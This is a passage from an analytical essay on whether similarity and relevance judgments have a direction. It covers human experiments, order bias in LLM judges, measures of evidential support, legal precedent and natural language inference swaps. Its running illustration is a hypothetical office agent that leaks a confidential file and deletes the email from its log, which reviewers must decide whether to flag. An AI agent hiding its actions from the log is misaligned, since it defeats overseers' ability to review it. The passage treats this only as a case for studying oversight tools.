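These are the same scores that the contrast model gave earlier. A follower of Tversky would say that China's many features count for more when China is the subject, so the similarity really is lower. Someone who believes in symmetric similarity would say that the two countries are equally similar in both directions, but that people give a lower rating when a prominent country is the subject. Both views predict the same rating for every pair, so pair ratings alone can't separate them as long as f is additive.

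### A test for item bias

Ratings can still show whether item biases are enough. Let Δ(a, b) be the rating of a with respect to b minus the rating of b with respect to a. If F leaves the total unchanged, the symmetric core cancels:

Δ(a, b) = [r(a) − c(a)] − [r(b) − c(b)]

Each bracket contains a single item's biases, so we can write Δ(a, b) = g(a) − g(b), where g(a) = r(a) − c(a). For three items, g(b) then cancels as well:

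Δ(a, b) + Δ(b, c) = g(a) − g(b) + g(b) − g(c) = Δ(a, c)

The differences must add up across pairs. Suppose Vietnam has a total salience of 10. With the weights above, each difference is 0.4 times the gap in total salience. The difference is therefore 0.8 for North Korea and Vietnam, 1.2 for Vietnam and China, and 2 for North Korea and China, which is the sum of the other two.

If an experimenter instead measured 0.8, 1.2 and −0.5, no set of item biases could produce all three numbers. Some of the asymmetry would have to come from the particular pairs, perhaps because people think of one country as having copied another. Such a result would count equally against the pure bias account and the contrast model with an additive f. If the differences add up, both accounts remain possible. To choose between them, a researcher would have to change something that should affect only the judging, as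 Kornbrot did with payoffs, and see whether the asymmetry changes too.

One practical difficulty is that rating scales are often nonlinear near their ends, so the raw differences may not add up even if the underlying ones do. A weaker version of the test avoids this problem. For any increasing function F, the sign of Δ(a, b) depends only on which item has the larger g, so the asymmetries can never form a cycle. If a is more similar to b than b is to a, and b is more similar to c than c is to b, then a must be more similar to c than c is to a.

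The test is also noisy because it combines six average ratings. If their errors are independent and equally large, the total has about 2.4 times the standard error of one average. Tversky and Gati's country effect was small, and a departure from additivity might be even smaller. The test is easier to run on a language model, which can rate the same pairs thousands of times.

### How robust the human asymmetry is

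All of this assumes there is an asymmetry to explain. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's finding and had trouble reproducing it.

Their first experiment used 12 pairs of animals and 12 pairs of countries. A separate group of 40 people had mostly agreed on which animal in each pair was bigger or fiercer, and which country was larger or more populous. Then 84 students rated similarity from 1 to 9, each seeing a given pair in only one direction. Some of them also rated pairs of toys, drinks and tools, in case the effect depended on a uniform list. When the list contained only animals and countries, the animals averaged 4.88 in both directions. The countries averaged 5.48 with the prominent one as referent and 5.39 with it as subject, which was not a reliable difference. With the mixed list, the country averages were 5.48 and 5.52. Five of the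 country pairs came from Tversky's study, and they showed no asymmetry either. The researchers also found none when they named the respect in which to compare, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?"

The second experiment had 30 more varied pairs, such as a zebra and a skunk, and 261 students. Students who also listed the features they had thought of gave average similarity ratings of 5.08 in one direction and 5.06 in the other. Those who only gave ratings averaged 4.60 and 4.54. Aguilar and Medin measured prominence in three ways, including Tversky and Gati's two, but even together these measures did not reliably predict which pairs would be asymmetric.

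The lists of features are a problem for both sides. In the similarity task, students listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, by an average of 57.1 to 51.1, as expected under Tversky's focusing hypothesis. So the question directed attention to the subject, but the ratings did not change as the contrast model predicts.

An asymmetry first appeared in the third experiment, where each person rated a pair in one direction and then immediately in the other. The average rating was 4.22 with the prominent item as referent and 3.97 with it as subject, and 9 of the 12 pairs differed in the predicted direction. In *An Investigation of the Similarity and Contrast Models*, Hanson similarly found no asymmetry when forward and reverse statements were rated separately, but found one when the two statements formed the ends of a single scale.

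This has two possible explanations. Having each person rate both directions side by side removes differences between people, so it may reveal a real effect otherwise too small to detect. It may also suggest to people that the two sentences should differ, which leads them to look for a difference. The second explanation fits the bias view better, but neither study rules out the first.

Aguilar and Medin also repeated a 1996 experiment by Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal, who had found a small asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar countries. With the same countries and procedure, the gap was less than a tenth of a point and not reliable. But Bowdle and Medin later found a larger gap than Tversky and Gati had. The asymmetry in human ratings is probably real under some conditions, but it's small, and researchers can't yet reliably predict when it will appear.

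### What the grammar contributes

Another reply to Tversky attributes the asymmetry to grammar. In "North Korea is similar to China", English uses the subject and complement positions to mark which thing is the point of reference. We say that the bicycle is next to the building, not that the building is next to the bicycle, even though "next to" is symmetric.

*Similar, and similar concepts* (1996), by Lila Gleitman and colleagues, tested this in five experiments. They found the same apparent asymmetry for 20 expressions that people intuitively consider symmetric, including "equal" and "identical". This is a serious problem for Tversky's use of paired sentences, because if swapping the names changes people's judgments even for "is equal to", the change can't show that the relation itself has a direction. Gleitman and Partee (2020), in *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates*, give the example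 "The least of the citizens is equal to the president" and its reversal. Both sentences assert the same equality, but the first seems to raise the citizen and the second to lower the president.

To show that a word's position in the sentence produces the effect, the researchers used nonsense words. Participants read "The zup is similar to the rif" and then said which of the two was more important, more famous, older and so on. On a scale from −1 (always the zup) to +1 (always the rif), the averages were 0.45 for importance, 0.41 for age, and 0.38 for both fame and size. An average of 0.45 means that participants chose the rif nearly three times in four. They knew nothing about zups or rifs, so their impression must have come from the sentence.

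People also change the imagined scene to suit the grammar. Asked when someone would say that a garage is next to a bicycle, one participant suggested a big statue of a bicycle with a little garage on wheels going round it.

The direction disappears when both names share the subject position, as in "North Korea and China are similar". Gleitman and Partee use this as a test for symmetric expressions. "John and Bill are similar" means that they are similar to each other, while "John is similar" sounds incomplete. In an earlier rating task, people rated the symmetry of "similar" at 3.94 out of 5, compared with 4.89 for "equal" and 2.44 for "love".

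The argument is strong against the evidence from sentences, such as people's preference for "North Korea is similar to Red China". It explains Tversky's experiment with flashed letters less well, because no sentence made either letter the subject, though an item bias could still account for that result.

The argument also does not apply to relevance. "The two cases are relevant" normally means that both bear on some third matter, not that they are relevant to each other, so "relevant", unlike "similar", fails the test.

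### Order effects in LLM judges

The closest well-studied counterpart in AI is the order effect in LLM judges that compare two answers to the same question. A sound judge should pick the same answer in either order, or call a tie in both.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE on this principle. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, for a total of 19,500 judgments. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs for which the second verdict is not the reverse of the first. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one model wrote all six answers, so they are much closer in quality.

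| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models on both sets. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so the human rates include ordinary disagreement and are not quite comparable. The model rates also include some randomness, since a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Part of the inconsistency seems to come from shifting standards. When a model first wrote down criteria for a question and then applied them to every pair, its inconsistency fell by 16.1 percent.

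Newer models still change their verdicts when the order of two responses is swapped. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, to compare chatbot responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. For each of six questions, such as which version read more naturally, the judges could choose either version or a tie. The most consistent judge changed its verdict after the swap 24.36 percent of the time, and the average was 31.40 percent.

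To estimate which placements readers or judges prefer, Ai and colleagues use a statistical model with a separate term for order. Without its allowance for ties, the probability that the version shown first wins is

P(first wins) = v₁e^δ / (v₁e^δ + v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the strengths of the two placements and δ is the order effect. Like Holman's formula, this separates what a judge thinks of the items from a bias in how it responds. If δ = 0.4 and the two versions are equally strong, whichever comes first wins about 60 percent of the time, so the favorite changes with the order. If one version is three times as strong, it wins about 82 percent of the time when it comes first and 67 percent when it comes second. It remains the favorite either way.

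A modest order effect should therefore reverse mainly close decisions, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found this pattern. Six small models compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality, all of which people had already rated. On readability, GPT-5.4 mini chose the same text after a swap in 66 percent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 percent of the furthest quarter. Its overall rate was 80 percent, so the closest quarter produced about two fifths of its reversals and the furthest about a twentieth. This helps explain the high reversal rates in *LLMAdBench*, where every pair is close by design.

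The distance between the texts in a pair also affects how much the reversals matter. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which was not statistically reliable with so few cases. A model's bias also varied by task. When GPT-5.4 mini was inconsistent, it favored the first text 97 percent of the time on readability but only 3 percent of the time on essays. An overseer who measured the bias on one task and used it to correct judgments on another could make those judgments worse.

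These results show that LLM judges have response biases, but they do not show a directional asymmetry. In "which answer is better?", neither answer is the subject or the referent, so swapping them changes only their positions. A preference for the first position also has no direct equivalent in a similarity rating, because the score belongs to the pair rather than to either item. If coming first added half a point to every score, it would do so in both directions and create no difference between them.

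Order can affect a similarity rating only if it matters which of the two items comes first. Suppose a judge compares a new run with an old leak and rates their similarity 7 when it reads the run first and 6 when it reads the leak first, however the question is worded. A tester who asks "is the run like the leak?" with the run first, and "is the leak like the run?" with the leak first, will find a one-point gap that looks like a directional asymmetry. If the tester keeps the run first and changes only the wording of the question, both ratings are 7.

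## The view that relevance ought to have a direction

On the third view, relevance should have a direction even if similarity has none, because a judgment of relevance is about whether a known item helps someone learn about or decide another. For example, an expert's decision about an old leak may settle what to do about a new run, but the run, which is still undecided, settles nothing about the leak.

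Philosophers of science, psychologists, search researchers and legal theorists have each worked out a version of this idea, mostly without reference to one another.

### Evidence and hypothesis

Suppose reviewers checked 100 runs of an office agent. The agent opened a confidential file in 50 runs (A), leaked something in 10 (B), and did both in 9. Then P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.1 and P(A and B) = 0.09. Nine of the 10 runs with a leak also had an opened file, so P(A|B) = 0.9. Nine of the 50 runs with an opened file also had a leak, so P(B|A) = 0.18.

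One way to measure how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H is the ratio P(H|E)/P(H), which is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the probability of the hypothesis:

- A leak as evidence of an opened file: 0.9/0.5 = 1.8
- An opened file as evidence of a leak: 0.18/0.1 = 1.8

The two ratios are always equal, because both reduce to P(A and B)/(P(A) × P(B)). Another measure is the difference P(H|E) − P(H), which is how far the probability moves:

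- A leak as evidence of an opened file: 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40
- An opened file as evidence of a leak: 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08

A reviewer who learns of a leak can be fairly sure that the agent opened a confidential file, but should still expect no leak after learning only that the agent opened such a file.

Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, use such cases to choose between measures. They use a playing card to show that E does not always support H as well as H supports E. Learning that a card is the seven of spades makes it certain that the card is black, but learning that it is black tells you very little about whether it is the seven of spades. The difference measure gives 1/2 for the inference to "black" and only 1/52 for the inference to "seven of spades", while the ratio measure gives 2 for both. They conclude that a good measure must not always give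 the same value in both directions. The contrast does not depend on certainty, since it remains if a reliable but fallible assistant reports the card.

They compare five measures that philosophers have proposed. For the leak and the opened file, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Leak as evidence of an opened file | Opened file as evidence of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: P(H given E) − P(H) | 0.40 | 0.08 |
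| Ratio: P(H given E) / P(H) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Carnap's measure: P(H and E) − P(H) × P(E) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Christensen's measure: P(H given E) − P(H given not E) | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Likelihood ratio: P(E given H) / P(E given not H) | 9 | 2.0 |

The card example rules out the ratio and Carnap's measure. Eells and Fitelson reject Christensen's measure because it makes E count for H exactly as much as the absence of E counts against H. But learning that a card is the seven of spades raises the probability that it is black by 50 percentage points, while learning that it is not the seven of spades lowers that probability by less than one. That leaves the difference and the likelihood ratio.

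Their argument rests on intuition, and a defender of the ratio could reply that the evidence doubles the probability in both directions. I would use the difference for oversight, because an overseer usually acts when a probability passes some threshold, and a rise from 10 to 18 percent will often not change what the overseer does.

Rudolf Carnap liked the symmetry of his measure. As Eells and Fitelson explain, he mainly wanted to express whether two things depend on each other at all, and that relation is symmetric. If a leak makes an opened file more likely, an opened file also makes a leak more likely. So in this field, direction affects how strong the support is but never whether there is any. Relevance becomes one-way once somebody sets a minimum strength. If evidence counts as relevant only when it raises the probability by at least 0.1, the leak is relevant to the opened file but not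 vice versa.

The difference measure also has a familiar structure. It equals the ratio minus 1, multiplied by the probability of the hypothesis:

P(H|E) − P(H) = (P(H|E)/P(H) − 1) × P(H)

In the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The factor 0.8 is the same in both directions, and the other factor belongs to a single item, much as in Holman's model, which has a symmetric core and a bias for each item. But here this second factor is the item's base rate, which is part of the right answer. Treating it as a bias and averaging the two directions would give 0.24, which is wrong for both questions.

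### From mouse to bat

Psychologists study a related inference by telling people that one kind of animal has an unfamiliar property and asking whether another kind has it too. Daniel Osherson and colleagues reported in 1990 that people generalize more readily from a typical member of a category to an unusual one than the reverse. For example, "Mice have property P, so bats have property P" seems stronger than "Bats have property P, so mice have property P".

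Their explanation, the similarity-coverage model, does not need directional similarity. For an argument from a to b, it adds two quantities:

strength(a → b) = w × sim(a, b) + (1 − w) × cov(a)

Here sim(a, b) is the similarity of the two animals. The coverage cov(a) is how similar a is to the members of the smallest category that contains both animals, in this case mammals. The weight w sets the balance between similarity and coverage. Suppose mice and bats have a similarity of 0.6, mice have a coverage of 0.7 and bats 0.4, and w = 0.5. The argument from mouse to bat then has a strength of 0.65, and the argument from bat to mouse 0.50. The gap comes entirely from coverage, which the model counts only for the animal in the premise. This fits a pattern that Heit (2000) lists in a review of such experiments. A typical animal in the premise makes the argument stronger, but researchers have no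 corresponding finding for the conclusion.

People may be right to reason this way. Suppose mice have 50 properties of the kind in question, bats have 60, and they share 45. A random property of mice then has a 45/50 (0.9) chance of belonging to bats, while a random property of bats has a 45/60 (0.75) chance of belonging to mice. This is the same calculation as in Tversky's ratio model when only the subject's distinctive features count. The asymmetry is correct here because bats have more properties of their own. If mice and bats had the same number of properties, the two chances would be equal, and it would be a mistake to judge one argument more likely to be right.

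The effect is also less dependable than the example suggests. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, asked 110 people to choose the stronger of two arguments. To test the asymmetry, they used 24 pairs of arguments each for mammals, birds and vehicles, chosen because the similarity-coverage model predicted the largest gaps for them. About nine people judged each pair. Participants clearly preferred the predicted direction for birds (p < 0.001), and the result for vehicles was borderline (p = 0.05). They showed no reliable preference for mammals, the category of the original example (p = 0.4). Neither of the two GPT models given the same test showed a reliable asymmetry in any category.

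Typicality also matters less to people who know a subject well. *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, by Medin, Coley and colleagues, describes a tree expert who is asked which of two diseases is more likely to affect all trees. He picks the disease of the river birch because birches catch diseases so easily that "if one gets it they all get it". On the next question, he picks the disease of the gingko because gingkos are so resistant that anything able to infect one must be very powerful. He felt that he had contradicted himself, but he hadn't, because each time he was using whatever he knew about the trees that bore on the question.

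Medin and colleagues propose that people assume a premise is informative about the conclusion and look for the reason why. A person who hears that skunks have some property thinks of stripes and smell, and if the conclusion is about zebras, stripes seem the likely link. The argument from zebras to skunks may be stronger than the reverse, because stripes are the zebra's one obvious feature, while a property of skunks might concern their smell instead.

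Causes can also give an inference a direction. It's easier to imagine a substance passing from gazelles to the lions that eat them than from lions to gazelles. Medin and colleagues tested several such pairs on American and Australian students, who rated arguments from 1 to 9. Ratings averaged 4.69 when the premise was the cause and 4.12 when it was the effect (p < .05). The students mentioned the causal link in 70 percent of their explanations for cause-to-effect arguments and 49 percent for the reverse.

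Unlike coverage, which is a property of one animal, a causal link depends on both members of a pair. Causal links could even form a circle, since grass feeds gazelles, gazelles feed lions, and dead lions feed the grass. If people's ratings followed such a circle, no set of item biases could explain them.

However, the same experiment shows that people's sense of what is relevant includes errors, so an asymmetry isn't correct merely because people show it. Students found an argument more convincing when its conclusion covered two animals instead of one, provided the extra animal supplied a missing link. For example, "grain has the property, so mice and hawks have it" can seem stronger than "grain has the property, so hawks have it", because hawks eat mice. Across such items, the average rating was 4.25 for two animals and 3.65 for one. But mice and hawks cannot both have the property unless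 hawks have it, so the longer conclusion can never be more probable.

### Covering a query and staying within it

In the Boolean model of search, a document is relevant only if it implies the query. This test is harsh, since a document that covers nine of ten required terms fails as completely as one that covers none.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed a graded version, in which a system should estimate how nearly the document implies the query. He expressed this as a probability of the query given the document, and tied the uncertainty to how much information one would have to add before the implication held. A report on a payroll email needs little added to answer a question about payroll data, while a report on office furniture needs nearly everything.

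Jian-Yun Nie then argued that a system should consider implication in both directions. A document has exhaustivity if it implies the query, meaning it covers everything the searcher asked about, and specificity if the query implies it, meaning it contains nothing else. A textbook can be exhaustive for a narrow question without being specific to it.

Counting words gives a rough version of both. Suppose the query is "email payroll". A long incident report contains 12 different terms, including both query terms, and a short note contains only "payroll".

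| Document | Share of the query that it covers | Share of it that the query covers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 2/2 = 1 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Short note | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 |

If the query and a document exchange roles, the two numbers in its row change places. A symmetric score has to merge them. For two sets of terms A and B, cosine similarity is

|A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|) = √(|A ∩ B|/|A| × |A ∩ B|/|B|)

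where the vertical bars count terms. The right-hand side is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. The incident report scores √(1 × 0.17), or about 0.41, and the short note scores √(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71. Cosine similarity therefore ranks the note first, although only the report deals with both parts of the query. A trained embedding doesn't count words in this way and may rank the two documents differently, but its cosine still cannot tell the searcher which of them covers the other.

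Which implication matters depends on the task. Someone with a question wants a document that covers the whole question, while someone checking a run against a rule needs to know whether the record of the run meets every condition of the rule. A rule against emailing payroll data to outsiders has three conditions, and it applies if the record meets all three, even though the record may mention 40 other things. If the record is the query and the rule is the stored document, the query has to imply the document. A search tool that rewards documents for covering the query might rank a long policy that touches on more of what happened above this short rule.

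### When one decision forces another

Lawyers need a stricter relation, because a court may have to follow a precedent whether or not it finds the old case instructive. The philosopher John Horty gave an influential account of when a precedent is binding, and Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) restate it in logical form in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*.

In Horty's result model, a case is a set of factors, and each factor favors one side. An earlier decision shows that the factors for the winning side outweighed those against it. A new case that is at least as strong for the same side must therefore have the same outcome. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, meaning "with even stronger reason". If Pro stands for the factors that favor the old outcome and Con for those that oppose it, the old case forces the outcome of the new one when

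Pro(old) ⊆ Pro(new) and Con(new) ⊆ Con(old)

The new case must have every factor that supported the old decision and no opposing factor that the old case lacked.

Suppose reviewers decide whether to flag an agent's emails. Three factors favor flagging: the email contains a confidential file (a), it goes outside the company (b), and the agent deletes it from the log (c). If the user asked for the email (x), that counts against flagging. An open leak has the factors {a, b | x} and a hidden leak has {a, b, c | x}, where the factors to the left of the bar favor flagging.

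If reviewers have flagged the open leak, they must also flag the hidden one, because it contains everything that justified the first decision plus a further reason to flag, and the user's request carries no more weight than before. If they have so far flagged only the hidden leak, they can still decide the open one either way, because it lacks c, the deletion, which may have been decisive.

The direction reverses if the outcome is "do not flag", because x then favors the outcome and a, b and c oppose it. If reviewers let the hidden leak pass, they must let the open leak pass too, since it has the same excuse and less against it. Letting the open leak pass leaves the hidden one undecided.

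| Earlier decision | What follows for the other case |
|---|---|
| Flag the open leak | Flag the hidden leak |
| Flag the hidden leak | Nothing |
| Do not flag the hidden leak | Do not flag the open leak |
| Do not flag the open leak | Nothing |

The facts of two cases don't by themselves determine which case could govern the other. A search program that compares only the descriptions of the cases, without the recorded decisions, therefore can't identify the direction of relevance. The same is true of a moderation system that looks up precedents this way.

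Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, turn Horty's condition into a formal relation, where one case is relevant to another if it would force the same outcome. They note that this relation is not reflexive, symmetric or transitive. To be reflexive, it would have to make every case relevant to itself, but a case without a decision cannot force an outcome, even in a case with identical facts. The two leaks show why the relation is not symmetric.

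If relevance were transitive, a first case would be relevant to a third whenever the first was relevant to a second and the second to the third. Suppose reviewers flag the open leak but then, against their own precedent, let the hidden leak pass. A user then asks an agent to send a confidential file to a colleague inside the company, which gives {a | x}. The open leak is relevant to the hidden leak, and the hidden leak, having passed, is relevant to the internal email. But the open leak is not relevant to the internal email, because the email lacks b. Transitivity fails in this way only when a decision in the chain conflicts with an earlier one.

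In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) also prove that if two precedents with opposite outcomes both apply to the same new case, each is relevant to the other. They give an example about stolen trade secrets. In both old cases, the plaintiff took security measures and the product could be reverse-engineered. In the first, the plaintiff had also told outsiders the secret, but still won. In the second, the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, but the plaintiff lost. These decisions contradict each other because the plaintiff with the stronger claim lost. In a new case with all four factors, the first precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and the second requires one for the defendant.

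Mutual relevance is rare in this model. Two cases with the same outcome are relevant to each other only if they have exactly the same factors. If two cases have opposite outcomes and one is relevant to the other, the relevance is always mutual, and at least one of the decisions broke with the standard that the other set. An overseer who found such a conflicting pair would want to review both decisions before relying on either.

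Written reasons can make mutual relevance more common. In Horty's other account, the reason model, the judge names the factors that justified the outcome, and the precedent binds any new case that has those factors and no additional opposing ones. Suppose reviewers flagged both leaks and gave the same reason both times, that the file left the company. Each decision then requires flagging the other leak, because the deletion was not part of the reason. A case bank that stores explanations along with labels may therefore contain more two-way precedents than the facts alone would suggest.

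Courts add two further conditions that are nearly always asymmetric. A precedent must be older than the case it governs and come from a court with authority over the deciding court. In England and Wales, the Supreme Court binds the Court of Appeal, but not vice versa.

The result model depends on someone correctly listing the factors, deciding which side each one favors, and recognizing them in a new record. A user's request might excuse an ordinary email but make a fraudulent one worse, in which case the request has no fixed side and the inference fails. The model also covers only the cases that a precedent settles, so it leaves out precedents that are useful only as a contrast.

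### Whether these are one relation

A critic could object that raising a probability, projecting a property, covering a query and forcing a decision are four different relations that only share the name "relevance". If so, the asymmetries found in the four fields are not four confirmations of the same claim.

For the two leaks, the direction of relevance depends on the task. The record of the hidden leak contains everything in the record of the open leak, so as a document it covers the open leak as a query. As evidence, the hidden leak supports the description of the open one more strongly than the reverse, since any email with a, b and c must have a and b. But a decision to flag carries over from the open leak to the hidden one. For induction, the direction would depend on which kind of leak is more typical. A designer who applied one field's direction to another task could therefore get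 it backwards.

I think the objection defeats any general rule about which way relevance runs, but a weaker claim survives. In all four relations, one item is given and the other is open, so exchanging them changes what the person knows and what they are trying to find out. A designer therefore has to say which question a tool is meant to answer before assuming that its scores should be symmetric. Sometimes they should be, because Carnap's question about mutual dependence has a symmetric answer, as does the question of how many factors two cases share.

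Someone who believes that similarity is symmetric can accept all this. Apart from causal links, the asymmetries in this section don't require similarity to have a direction, because each comes from combining something the pair shares with facts about the individual items. When one fact is evidence for another, the shared part is the probability that both are true, and the separate parts are their base rates. The two leak cases share two factors for flagging and one against, whichever comes first. An overseer can recover the direction by also counting each case's own factors and checking which case has a decision and what it was, none of which is contained in a single cosine score.

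## Do language models judge the two directions differently?

Few researchers have asked language models to compare the same two things in both directions, and most of those who did used models that are now at least two years old. The most direct test repeats Tversky and Gati's experiment with countries. Other tests use inductive arguments, contradictions and facts about the world, where the correct answer in each direction is often clearer.

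### The country experiment with language models

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, gave Tversky and Gati's 21 pairs of countries to eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. The models rated similarity from 0 to 20, and the researchers worded the question in three ways:

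- "Degree": assess the degree to which North Korea is similar to China.
- "Is": is North Korea similar to China?
- "And": how similar are North Korea and China?

The researchers ran each wording at four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and near zero a model almost always gives its most likely answer. With eight models and three wordings, this made 96 settings. In each one, the researchers compared the ratings for the two orders across all 21 pairs. They counted a setting as showing the human asymmetry if ratings were higher with the less prominent country first and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

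A second experiment put both orders into one prompt, so that the model gave two scores in the same reply. Uprety and colleagues expected that people would give the same score twice, because most people think of similarity as symmetric. To count as human-like, a setting therefore had to show the asymmetry in separate prompts and no reliable difference in the joint prompt. They report that 9 of the 96 settings met both criteria, although their table lists only eight:

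| Model | Temperature | Wording | p, separate prompts | Joint prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | Degree | 0.035 | Equal scores |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | Is | 0.022 | Equal scores |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | Is | 0.018 | Equal scores |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | Degree | 0.036 | p = 0.773 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.5 | Degree | 0.034 | p = 0.848 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | And | 0.017 | p = 0.051 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | And | 0.024 | p = 0.859 |
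| Mistral 7B | 1.5 | And | 0.046 | p = 0.391 |

This is weak evidence. If no model had any asymmetry, about 5 of the 96 settings would still pass a 5 percent test by chance. If the settings were independent, eight or more would pass about 11 percent of the time, and nine or more about 5 percent. They are not independent, because they share the same countries and each model appears 12 times, so unusually high or low totals are more likely. However, the joint-prompt criterion may have excluded some settings that did show the asymmetry, and the researchers don't report how many. They conclude that the models largely show no significant asymmetry.

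The passes also don't look like a stable property of any model. GPT-4 passed with one wording at one temperature, and Llama 3 8B passed only with a different wording. Three of the eight passes come from "how similar are North Korea and China?", in which neither country is the subject or the referent, so these are order effects. That wording passed in 3 of 32 settings (9 percent), compared with 5 of 64 (8 percent) for the two wordings with a subject and a referent. If grammatical role mattered, we would expect the second rate to be higher, though the numbers are too small to conclude much. Even in those five settings, the subject is also the country the model reads first, so order could explain those passes too.

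The joint prompt is a doubtful test of whether models judge as people do. In Aguilar and Medin's experiments, an asymmetry appeared only when people rated both directions in succession, the opposite of what Uprety and colleagues expected. GPT-4 and both Llama 3 models gave equal scores in every joint prompt, but they could have copied the first score when writing the second.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), compares how models and people judge similarity within sets of three words. Its examples suggest that people sometimes match words by association, such as "cat" and "meow", while models more often match words for the same type of thing, such as "cat" and "rat". This difference isn't one of direction, but human word associations are often strongly directional, so a model that judges mainly by type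 might show less asymmetry than people do.

A replication would also have to control for position, which can affect models even where it doesn't affect people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with questions about a man and a woman in various professions. Both models answered differently depending on whether the man came first, and the size of the effect varied greatly between professions. Order had no reliable effect on the answers of about 600 people. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* reports stronger position effects in newer models than in their predecessors.

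### Inductive arguments

Han and colleagues found no reliable asymmetry in either GPT model when they tested arguments such as the one from mice to bats, but they could easily have missed one. On each trial, the person or model saw the two arguments labeled A and B and chose one of six answers, from "Argument A is much stronger" to "Argument B is much stronger". The researchers then counted how often the answer favored the argument that theory predicts to be stronger, which gave these p-values:

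| | Mammals | Birds | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | < 0.001 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The test was much less sensitive for the models than for people, because people gave roughly 220 judgments in each category, while each model judged each of the 24 pairs once. A model has to favor the same direction in at least 18 of the 24 pairs to reach p < 0.05. A split of 17 to 7 gives p = 0.06, which is GPT-3.5's value. A model that preferred one direction 65 percent of the time would usually fall short of significance.

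GPT-4 did, however, reliably favor arguments from typical animals when the conclusion was about a whole category. For instance, it would tend to judge "dogs have the property, so all mammals have it" stronger than the same argument from hedgehogs. Typicality affected its answers, but not enough to produce a detectable asymmetry when two animals traded places. Han and colleagues tried four prompts on GPT-4 and reported the one with the best overall results, which asked the model to write down its reasoning first, so a poor prompt probably doesn't explain the lack of a detectable asymmetry.

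The results for GPT-3.5 are harder to interpret because its answers often depended on which argument came first. In an earlier study, the same group used both orders of each pair, and GPT-3.5 showed the expected effects of similarity and typicality. Without that control, these effects disappeared. A position effect could have hidden an asymmetry in the same way.

### Contradiction, which has to be symmetric

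People can disagree about whether judgments of similarity and inductive strength should match in both directions, but judgments of contradiction must match. If A rules out B, the two cannot both be true, so B also rules out A. A model that finds a contradiction in only one direction has made a mistake.

Researchers usually test this with natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Swapping the two sentences should preserve a contradiction but usually not an entailment.

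Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, applied this swap to six models of the time. They scored each answer against the original label, so a sound model should keep its score on contradictions and lose most of its score on entailments. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Contradictions, original | Contradictions, swapped | Entailments, original | Entailments, swapped |
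|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 85.9% | 68.2% | 88.0% | 8.7% |
| ESIM | 86.1% | 70.1% | 88.4% | 32.4% |
| KIM | 84.5% | 79.6% | 89.5% | 9.5% |
| ADV | 75.1% | 64.6% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

The drop on contradictions probably comes from how people wrote the training data. Paid workers saw a premise and had to write a hypothesis that contradicted it, and they often took the easy route of using words such as "no" and "nobody". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contained such a word. After the swap, the word is in the premise, and the cue is gone. This is a clear case of what the bias view describes, because contradiction is symmetric and the asymmetry comes from a single sentence and its position. The ADV model made the opposite error and still labeled 86 percent of the swapped entailments as entailments, as if entailment were symmetric too.

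Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, measured the problem in BERT on 100,000 pairs of photo captions. When BERT labeled one order a contradiction, it gave the other order a different label about 60 percent of the time. This happened in only about 18 percent of all pairs, because BERT labeled most pairs as non-contradictions in both orders. The problem therefore looks about three times as large when those pairs are excluded.

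Their remedy was to add a penalty during training:

penalty = |log c(P, H) − log c(H, P)|

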